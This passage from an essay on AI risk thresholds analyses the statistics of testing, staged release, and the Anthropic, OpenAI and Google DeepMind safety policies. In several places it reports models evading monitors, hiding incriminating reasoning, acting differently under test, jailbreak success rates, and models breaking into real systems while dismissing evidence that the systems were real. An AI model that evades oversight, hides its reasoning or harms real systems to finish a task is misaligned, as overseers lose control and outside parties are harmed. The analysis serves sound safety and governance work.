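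independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,500 cases are worth about 273, so a perfect result puts the error rate below about 1.1% instead of 0.2%. If the results for each patient are always the same, they are worth only 150. Test developers who generate thousands of cases by rewording a few hundred have the same problem.

The test cases also have to resemble the cases the system will handle. Suppose the assistant is wrong for 0.1% of adults and 5% of children on dialysis. In a test where these children make up 2% of the patients, its average error rate is just under 0.2%, which would be acceptable for the pump. On a ward where they make up 20% of the patients, the same assistant's error rate would be 1.1%.

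Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that the RAND calculation likewise assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. In October 2025, according to Understanding AI, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't qualified for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. A driver trying to pass it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Millions of safe miles on city streets were poor evidence about what the car would do on a freeway.

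By the same arithmetic, if an assistant fails on one input in 10,000, an attacker who tries 30,000 random inputs has a 95% chance of finding at least one that causes a failure. Most attackers will choose their inputs more cleverly. A hospital that worries about someone hiding instructions in a patient's notes therefore needs people to try to break the system. If they fail, that is evidence only about the methods they tried.

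Larger samples don't help, either, if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, because the results apply only to its behaviour under test. This can happen without any intent to deceive, for example if the model has learned from its training data to take extra care with neatly written cases that have complete charts. The hospital can reduce the difference by testing on real charts, with their gaps and typing errors, in the same software as the live system. It can then compare the test error rate with the rate in a random sample of live cases. Matching rates give some reassurance about ordinary errors, but a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances could still pass this check.

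### Releasing the system in stages

Since no test before release can settle these questions, the hospital can let the assistant start where mistakes do little harm, and give it more authority as its record grows:

1. In shadow mode, the assistant proposes doses that nobody acts on, and a reviewer later checks them. At 27 cases a day, 1,500 cases take about eight weeks.
2. In deployment A, a pharmacist checks every dose, and the hospital plants errors to measure the catch rate.
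3. The assistant sets the pump on a few beds, with a dose cap and a nurse watching.
4. The hospital adds more beds if the results stay within its limits.

Before each stage, the hospital should write down which results would move the assistant to the next stage or return it to an earlier one. Otherwise, staff who have grown used to the assistant may explain away a bad result.

In shadow mode, the assistant's errors harm nobody, so the hospital can learn from the serious ones without waiting for an injury. Littlewood and Strigini mention a related option, accepting a less demanding target early in a system's life. They regard that as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, since engineers can't supply evidence that doesn't exist yet. Waymo also expanded gradually, from 74,000 miles a year in Phoenix in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024.

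The drawback is that a small stage exposes few patients and so produces little evidence, though it can still reveal a very bad system quickly. If the third stage covers a tenth of the hospital's cases, or 1,000 a year, the 1% model will more likely than not get through the year without a serious error, although its rate of serious errors is five times the limit for the pump. Showing that a system met the limit would take 30 years at that pace.

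Updates make this worse. If the vendor releases a new version every six months, no version handles more than 5,000 cases at the hospital, and even a perfect record would only show that its rate of serious errors is below 0.06%, six times the limit for the pump. Ten similar hospitals that pooled their records could reach 50,000 cases in the same period, but they would need to run the same version with the same safeguards and tell one another about their mistakes.

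Evidence from an early stage may also not carry over to a later one. In deployment A, a pharmacist may correct a patient's weight in the chart before the assistant's next dose. If the assistant were controlling a pump, it would keep using the wrong weight. Its doses would also change the patient's blood pressure, and therefore the next readings it receives. In shadow mode those readings reflect staff decisions, so the hospital can't observe this feedback until the assistant controls a pump.

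Waymo cites modelling by RAND in which releasing driverless cars early prevented more harm than waiting for better ones, even if the early cars were only slightly safer than human drivers. The argument could apply to a hospital with no pharmacist at night. But it assumes the system is already at least a little better than the alternative, which is what the early stages are supposed to test. It also assumes failures happen one at a time, so that someone can stop the release after the first few. Staged release offers much less protection against a fault that stays hidden through every small trial and then affects all the pumps at once.

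## Where AI companies' frontier safety policies set their thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a frontier safety policy for models that could do enormous harm. The policy sets out how the company will decide whether to keep training such a model, let its own staff use it or sell it. A hospital can release a dosing assistant in stages because it controls the pump, the screen and the pharmacists' workload, which the company that trained the underlying model does not.

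OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems.

### Ability and use in Anthropic's table

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on July 8, 2026. Its main table lists four thresholds in a column headed "Capability or usage threshold". Beside each one, Anthropic describes what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

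Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and both depend only on what the model can do. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. The higher one is for new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model for work that would otherwise require one of the few hundred leading specialists.

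A model could cross either threshold in an ordinary chat window. The deployment would be advisory, since a person would read the answer and decide whether to act on it, but having a person decide offers no protection when that person wants the weapon.

Anthropic's threshold for "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" depends on how a system is used as well as what it can do. A misaligned system is, roughly, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity to pursue goals independently and to deceive. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this risk to matter first inside AI companies, where a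 model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. It may later matter in governments too.

The same model can therefore be below this threshold in one job and above it in another. Answering homework questions wouldn't put it above the threshold, but working on a company's training code with broad credentials might. The hospital's assistant would stay below the threshold even in deployment C, because nothing it could do to an infusion pump would make a global catastrophe more likely.

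Anthropic doesn't define how much reliance counts as heavy or how much access counts as extensive. The threshold also doesn't depend on whether a person approves the system's actions. Code review and restricted access count later, as measures that could help show that a system above the threshold is safe. The device regulators' forum likewise categorises software before considering any risk controls. An advantage of this order is that a company can't get a system below the threshold by adding a reviewer who approves everything.

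The remaining threshold, for automated research, can be crossed in two ways. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or AI progress could double in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic's example of normal progress is a ninefold gain in a year from more computing power and better algorithms combined. At double speed, a year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain. A developer can't tell from a test score whether progress has doubled in speed, because that depends on what happens once people use the models.

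### What Anthropic commits to

Crossing a threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. For misaligned systems, the company recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its systems won't commit the kind of sabotage described. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it. It does firmly commit to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, describing what its models can do, how they tend to behave, how it monitors them and how much risk remains.

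Anthropic argues that one company can't control the total risk. If it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace of development, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It therefore promises to delay a model only in narrower circumstances. For example, it will do so if it has or is about to have a model over the automated-research threshold, has clear evidence that no competitor is close, and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the features that such policies share, but Anthropic's conditions now depend partly on its rivals.

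Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover any internal model that the company is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research, even if no customer has access to it. A model that only answered researchers' questions wouldn't qualify on that ground. This distinction between acting and advising affects what Anthropic must disclose, but doesn't limit how it can use the model.

### Arguments that rest on what a model can't do

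If the risk of sabotage by a developer's AI systems is only plausible, Anthropic's policy lets the developer start with a fairly simple safety argument that relies heavily on what the systems can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably also need monitoring, restrictions on the systems, and evidence that they aren't inclined to deceive or sabotage.

So although use helps to define the threshold, the first case for safety above it may rest mostly on what the model can't do. That argument gets weaker as models improve, even if the deployment stays the same. After a model update, a dose cap on the hospital's pump would still work, but a claim that the assistant isn't capable enough to get around the cap would need checking again.

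Better models can also undermine the evidence used to assess them. Anthropic won't guarantee that it can keep meeting its standard, because AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. It also warns that models above the automated-research threshold might do much of the research behind a risk assessment, so the developer should consider whether the models have tampered with key evidence.

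### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability and sets two levels for each. At the High level, a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it creates a meaningful risk of a kind that has no precedent.

| Ability | High | Critical | Safeguards at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human help, given the equipment | Security controls, plus protection against misuse before external deployment |
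| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal | Security controls, protection against misuse for external deployment, and protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment |
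| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research | Security controls |

OpenAI's framework assigns each model a capability level, but some of the safeguards it requires also depend on where OpenAI deploys the model. A model with High cybersecurity capability needs safeguards against malicious users once people outside the company have access. If OpenAI's internal use of the model is "large-scale", a term the framework doesn't define, the model needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour, because a model that could get past the company's monitoring could undermine every other safeguard.

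Several Critical definitions include the phrase "without human intervention", which describes what the model could do alone. The phrase therefore doesn't separate models that are deployed to advise from models that are deployed to act. A model that can attack a bank unaided is Critical even if OpenAI requires a person to approve each of its commands. Deployments A and C would likewise have the same level because they use the same model.

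A change in deployment can still require a new assessment if it means the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI's examples are releasing a model's weights and letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). This rule resembles the invalidation list in an Agent Reliability Profile, but it covers only OpenAI's own changes, and only those that might bring a model to one of the tracked levels, so a hospital connecting the model to a pump wouldn't require a new assessment.

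### The first Critical model

In April 2025, OpenAI had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework again before it had one. It hadn't yet worked out which safeguards would be enough at that level. Until it did, the framework required it to halt further development of any model that reached it.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. It had rated no earlier model above High for cybersecurity. OpenAI tightened its controls without waiting for a definite finding, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them. This is a cautious way to use a threshold, because it treats uncertainty about the model as a reason for more protection.

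In a separate incident in July, an unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Astra wasn't involved. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any safeguard that a company switches on only above a certain level of ability can fail in this way, because the company may underestimate a model and leave the safeguard off when it is needed.

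In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment. It had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned run.

OpenAI restarted that run on August 28. Four days later, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) declared Astra the company's first Critical model. In tests by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI concluded in the same post that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and released the model on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra.

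It is debatable whether this followed the rule about halting development. OpenAI stopped some work, continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and resumed the large run after introducing new safety and security requirements. If those requirements count as a standard for Critical models, which was for OpenAI to decide, the company complied at least from that point on.

### The evidence that the risk was low enough

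The main numbers in OpenAI's case for release compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. In another set of tests, researchers gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

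These are large improvements, but neither figure measures the rate of severe harm. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried 20 of them would have an 83% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other layers of protection, including classifiers that inspect requests and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts. It also limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first. The overall risk therefore depends on how often all the layers fail together, which the refusal rate doesn't measure. In the cheating test, finding no cheating in 100 independent runs would still be consistent with a true rate of nearly 3%.

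But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling the reasoning it writes down before it acts, and less likely to include incriminating details there. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded in sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these were adversarial tests and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, the company relies on those monitors as a second line of defence, and that defence is weaker for Astra than for Sol.

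### Safeguards that depend on tools

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it extended the rule to all internal tool use, and at release it added monitoring of all external tool use. Tools let a model run code, send messages or change files, so this rule comes closer than the High and Critical levels to separating advice from action.

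This separation is coarse. The rule requires monitoring for an agent that only looks up journal articles and for one that transfers money, because both use tools. Hsu and colleagues' classes of action would put the first at A1 and the second at A9. But a company can apply the tool rule without estimating how dangerous each tool is, so the rule is harder to get wrong.

The monitoring can also stop a task. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, OpenAI may then ask the user to review the action before the model continues, but the user may approve it by reflex, as users of Anthropic's coding agent do with most permission prompts. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task simply stops. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes stop legitimate work, including long-running agents. A hospital that used Astra in deployment C would therefore need a way to keep the drug flowing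 when a safeguard against cyberattacks interrupted its dosing assistant.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards by stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. Before and during internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour closely, and for external deployment it adds protection against misuse at scale. Isolation alone had not contained its most capable models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors most internal and external uses, including all internal uses with tools.

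OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. In August, the company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm or pause the work. By November, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. These response times limit how long a failure lasts once it is detected, but not how often failures happen or how many go undetected.

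OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, as in aviation. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify its practices.

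### Google DeepMind and the three policies compared

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches one when its abilities could create a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. The levels cover misuse for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, as well as the acceleration or automation of AI research. The framework's approach to misalignment is exploratory and considers whether a model understands its situation and can evade oversight well enough to undermine human control. Anthropic's corresponding threshold also requires that people rely on the model and that the model have the access it would need to cause harm.

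Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a relevant capability level. The 2025 version of its frontier safety policy extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models with advanced AI research abilities, because such models could cause harm even if they are never released to customers.

| Company | What triggers a threshold | Does it separate advising from acting? | Does it state an acceptable failure rate? | Who judges |
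|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ability, for weapons; reliance, access and ability together, for sabotage; ability or a faster pace of progress, for automated research | Partly. Access and reliance count, but a person's approval doesn't | No | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with outside review in some cases |
| OpenAI | Ability | Not in the levels, though safeguards vary with the stage of deployment and the use of tools | No | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal group; the board can reverse the decision |
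| Google DeepMind | Ability | Not in the levels, though large-scale internal use can require a review | No | The company's own governance bodies |

### Harms below the bar

If 1,000 hospitals adopted deployment C and each had five serious harms a year, the total would be 5,000 a year. That would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm if the injuries were grave enough, but OpenAI still wouldn't track the ability involved under its framework. It tracks an ability only if five criteria are met, one of which is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021. Wrong doses don't meet that criterion because hospitals were giving them to patients long before then.

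OpenAI sets its threshold so high because it believes the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size, and it has other safeguards for lesser harms. Anthropic leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. This division of work is sensible inside a company, but a hospital would be mistaken to treat a model's clearance under one of these policies as evidence that it recommends safe drug doses, because nobody was testing for that.

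### A standard without a number

OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but doesn't specify how low the probability must be. It asks its staff to choose how to measure each safeguard and how effective the safeguard must be. As one piece of evidence, it suggests a study showing that users with the relevant expertise reliably understand a monitor's warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs, which is close to measuring a catch rate. But the framework doesn't publish any required levels, and they would apply to individual safeguards rather than to the remaining risk.

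The reactor calculation shows why a company might hesitate to name a figure. Suppose it would tolerate a one in 1,000 chance of severe harm a year, and 1,000 people a year seriously try to cause such harm with its model. Its safeguards could then fail against at most one attacker in a million. If only ten people tried, the safeguards could fail against one in 10,000. Nobody knows how many attackers there will be, and attackers adapt to the safeguards, so the company would be deriving a precise target from a guess.

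That is a good objection to publishing a failure rate for safeguards as though it were a measurement, but a weaker one to publishing the tolerable risk. A company can decide how much risk it would accept without knowing how much there is. If it doesn't publish the level it would accept, outsiders can't tell whether it found the remaining risk to be tiny or found it substantial and accepted it.

### Companies that judge themselves

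At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members are appointed by company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the decision and can do so without the group. The Michael Dukakis Institute praises OpenAI for disclosing an unusual amount about Astra, including facts against its own interest, but objects that Critical, the top level, is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI". Outsiders can't tell whether another developer's top level means the same thing.

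Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on its risk assessments. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models already being dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model over the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. Company bodies decide whether both conditions hold. The Trust can request a review at other times, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers see almost everything and can publish their criticisms, but they can't block a release.

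Anthropic and OpenAI both give outsiders some role, and Anthropic concedes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for their systems' safety and whether the arguments are good enough. For now, it treats outside review as an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it. Self-assessment did lead OpenAI to delay training and use a lot of computing power for monitoring, but those decisions followed a break-in that its earlier safeguards had missed.

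### Why the companies moved away from precise thresholds

Anthropic's early policies were more specific. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, because they could miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also downgraded a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, because it decided that the level of ability it had first considered didn't call for stronger safeguards. For later models it gave up fixed lists of controls, which it had found "overly rigid".

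Even the broader thresholds were hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out took judgments "more subjective than we would like". It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that safety wouldn't rest on those judgments alone.

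Anthropic then revised its definition of the threshold twice in five months. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which readers could take to mean either twice as much progress in AI or twice as much output per researcher. In April, Anthropic specified progress in AI. In July, it decided that the threshold wouldn't be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research while other sources of progress slowed down, leaving the overall pace the same, because the trend might well continue without accelerating. Anthropic says the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

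This history supports the companies' claim that nobody could have written good thresholds years ahead. It also means that Anthropic was refining its definition as its models approached the threshold, much like a hospital that decides how many harms to tolerate after seeing the assistant's score. The April revision was clearly an improvement, and the others may have been too, but the company still had an interest in the result.

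Thresholds are hardest to set for harms that have never happened. Nobody has seen an AI system sabotage its successor, so a company has to define the danger and the test for it at the same time. A hospital, by contrast, already knows what a wrong dose is and can count how often one is given.

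## When a threshold has to attach to the model itself

A hospital that approves a dosing assistant controls only how it is used on its own wards. Thousands of other people will use the same underlying model for purposes the hospital knows nothing about, and a few of them will want to hurt someone. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes between two kinds of safety work. Downstream work assesses a system in its setting, such as a self-driving car on particular roads. Upstream work deals with dangers that don't depend on any one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Thresholds on deployments are downstream, so they can't prevent some harms, because there is no deployment for anyone to approve or reject.

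### When the user wants the harm

Device regulators classify software by its stated purpose, and the error-rate formula counts wrong answers. Neither approach works when a user wants help making a pathogen, because the user chooses the consequence and correct answers cause the harm. In this case, a more reliable model is more dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the main opposing argument in *AI safety is not a model property*. They think a model usually can't distinguish good uses from bad ones because it lacks the context. A phishing email is an ordinary email that asks someone to click on a link. The malicious part is the linked page, which the model never sees, so a model that reliably refused to help with phishing would have to refuse to write emails. Similarly, most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary questions about biology. They would put most defences where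 attackers use the output, as with email scanners. They make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

This is a good argument against relying on refusals, but a threshold doesn't have to lead to refusals. A developer whose model crosses one can restrict who gets access, look for suspicious patterns across an account's requests, or keep the model in-house. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of monitoring far easier than building safety into the model. They also want testers to find out what the newest models let attackers do, so that defenders have early warning. Such testing, like a capability threshold, requires measuring a model's abilities before anyone has described a deployment.

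Defences outside the model also work better for some harms than for others. A scanner can delete a phishing email after someone sends it, but nobody can recall a pathogen once people are infected. Software flaws are in between, because developers can fix them if they have time. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor rated as low the added risk from open models that find such flaws automatically. Two years later, OpenAI's Astra, a closed model, could use such flaws to break into a well-protected browser. Unless somebody tests a model like this before release, defenders can't fix the flaws before attackers get the model.

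*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong at the model level and others at the deployment level, and that choosing between them takes judgment. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, offers a more definite test, under which limits on developers are most justified where a single event could do large-scale harm and no downstream developer could be held responsible for it. A pathogen meets both conditions, but the infusion pump doesn't, because the hospital, or whoever built its dosing system, can be held responsible.

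### When someone else has the weights

An approval binds only the organisation that holds it, so it doesn't constrain someone who steals a model's weights or downloads published ones. That person also avoids many safeguards, such as classifiers that inspect requests and staff who watch accounts, because these are part of the developer's service. The model's trained refusals are in the weights, but the new holder can often remove them with further training. A developer that plans to publish its weights, or might have them stolen, therefore has to assess what the model could do without any safeguards.

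Publication is also permanent. The hospital can switch off the assistant if its approval lapses, but a developer can't switch off copies of the model on other people's computers.

One objection is that withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already public. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want developers to assess marginal risk, or how much a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. This is sensible, but the result depends on what the baseline includes. Koessler and colleagues point out that if companies include models they expect competitors to release, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

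### One flaw in 1,000 hospitals

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same assistant, and each accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a failure that kills one patient. If the failures are independent, the chance that no hospital has one in a given year is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If the failures all have one cause, such as a faulty update, they happen at every hospital or at none.

| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
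|---|---|---|
| Average deaths per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with no deaths | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more deaths in a year | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of 1,000 deaths in a year | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

Each hospital's own risk is the same in both columns, so a hospital can't tell from its own figures which column it is in. Pooling the hospitals' records wouldn't help much either. If the failures share a cause, one year without a death in 1,000 hospitals is only one year of evidence, rather than the 1,000 years that would put the annual failure rate below 0.3% by the rule of three.

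Regulators often set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a study in which the acceptable yearly chance of 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. British limits for transporting dangerous substances were among the more lenient, with the acceptable chance set at one in a million and the unacceptable chance at one in 10,000. The shared flaw is ten times as likely as that unacceptable level.

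Most real systems would fall between the two columns. If the shared cause accounted for only 1% of each hospital's risk, the yearly chance of 1,000 deaths would be one in 100,000. That is still ten times the acceptable level under the British limits, yet a hospital reviewing its own deployment would have little reason to worry about 1% of a risk it had already accepted.

Buying from different vendors may help hospitals less than they expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. These figures don't measure how often models fail together, and some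 wrong answers are tempting to everyone, which could explain part of the agreement.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how similarly models behave and fail, because counting providers may overstate how diverse the models are.

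Shared models can also do harm without a sudden failure. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If every employer ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of them were presumably poor matches whom careful recruiters would also have rejected. However, no employer could tell from its own shortlist that the others had rejected the same people.

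So somebody has to assess all the deployments together, and a developer or regulator is better placed to do that than a hospital. A usage threshold would suit this better than a capability threshold, because a mediocre model in 1,000 hospitals poses a larger shared risk than a highly capable one in three. Each update would face stricter tests as more hospitals come to rely on the model. The hospitals can also make it less likely that they all fail together. If each has its own dose cap, and the caps fail independently one time in 100, a faulty update would kill patients at about ten hospitals instead of 1,000.

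### Harm before release

Approving deployments also does nothing to prevent harm that happens before deployment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three outside organisations during tests. The models' task was to break into a simulated target, and Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor the firm that built the tests had noticed. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds for release, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

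Anthropic first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By August 31, it blamed both in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In a fuller assessment published in September, Anthropic found that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to do harm to complete the task. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

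A test is arguably a deployment too, since it gives a model tools, permissions and a setting. An Agent Reliability Profile for these tests would have required someone to check that the network was closed, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But the developer still has to decide how much isolation a test needs, and that depends on what the model could do if it got out. The same misconfiguration would have been harmless with a model that couldn't break into anything. The developer runs the test because it doesn't yet know what the model can do, so it has to choose the level of isolation from a forecast based on earlier models and early results.

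The threshold would also have had to be fairly low. In the first three incidents, the models used basic techniques, so a threshold for attacks on well-protected systems might not have applied. A capability threshold also doesn't measure recklessness. When Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in a simulation, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did harm only after concluding, correctly in this case, that the setting was simulated, so they might behave better on real systems.

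### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

Developers can measure a model's abilities more reliably than its risk, but that doesn't tell them which level of ability is too dangerous. Koessler and colleagues propose working it out from a risk threshold:

1. Society or the company decides how much risk of a particular harm is acceptable.
2. Analysts build a risk model, which traces the ways a model's abilities could lead to that harm.
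3. They find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit unless the developer added safeguards. This becomes the capability threshold.
4. The developer tests its models and acts when one crosses the threshold.

Suppose a society will accept an additional one in 100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Ten groups a year attempt such an attack, and without AI each has a one in 10 million chance of success. The model can then add at most one in a million to each group's chance, making success up to 11 times as likely. Analysts would estimate how capable a model would have to be to help that much, perhaps by comparing how well novices perform harmless stand-in tasks with and without a model. The developer would set its capability threshold just below that level.

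With this method, a developer can measure the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and avoid accidentally being much stricter about one than the other. The developer also sets the acceptable risk in advance, as the hospital should before it tests its assistant. Koessler and colleagues would use computing power, the basis of the EU's threshold, only as an initial filter to identify models that need closer scrutiny.

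They don't want the risk threshold to decide the matter alone. A company could keep a capability threshold that looks too lax if it had good reason to distrust the risk estimate, or if the capability had large benefits. A company that exceeded a risk threshold could instead have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. This is prudent while the estimates are poor, but it also gives a company plenty of room to justify going ahead.

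### Who should set the limits

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how much they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement, in shortened form | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
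| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| Capability thresholds should indicate when a system needs more safeguards | 1.21 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |
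| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts firmly rejected letting each AI company set its own thresholds, the arrangement closest to companies' own safety policies. They supported both capability and risk thresholds but were lukewarm about deriving one from the other. On a similar statement, that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, people in the private sector averaged −0.08 and everyone else 0.70. The two groups also disagreed about setting separate thresholds for models with published weights, averaging −0.42 and 0.52 respectively. In a public consultation alongside the survey, 14 of the 45 participants suggested thresholds based on a system's deployment context or the number of people it reaches, so support for model-level thresholds doesn't imply opposition to deployment-based ones.

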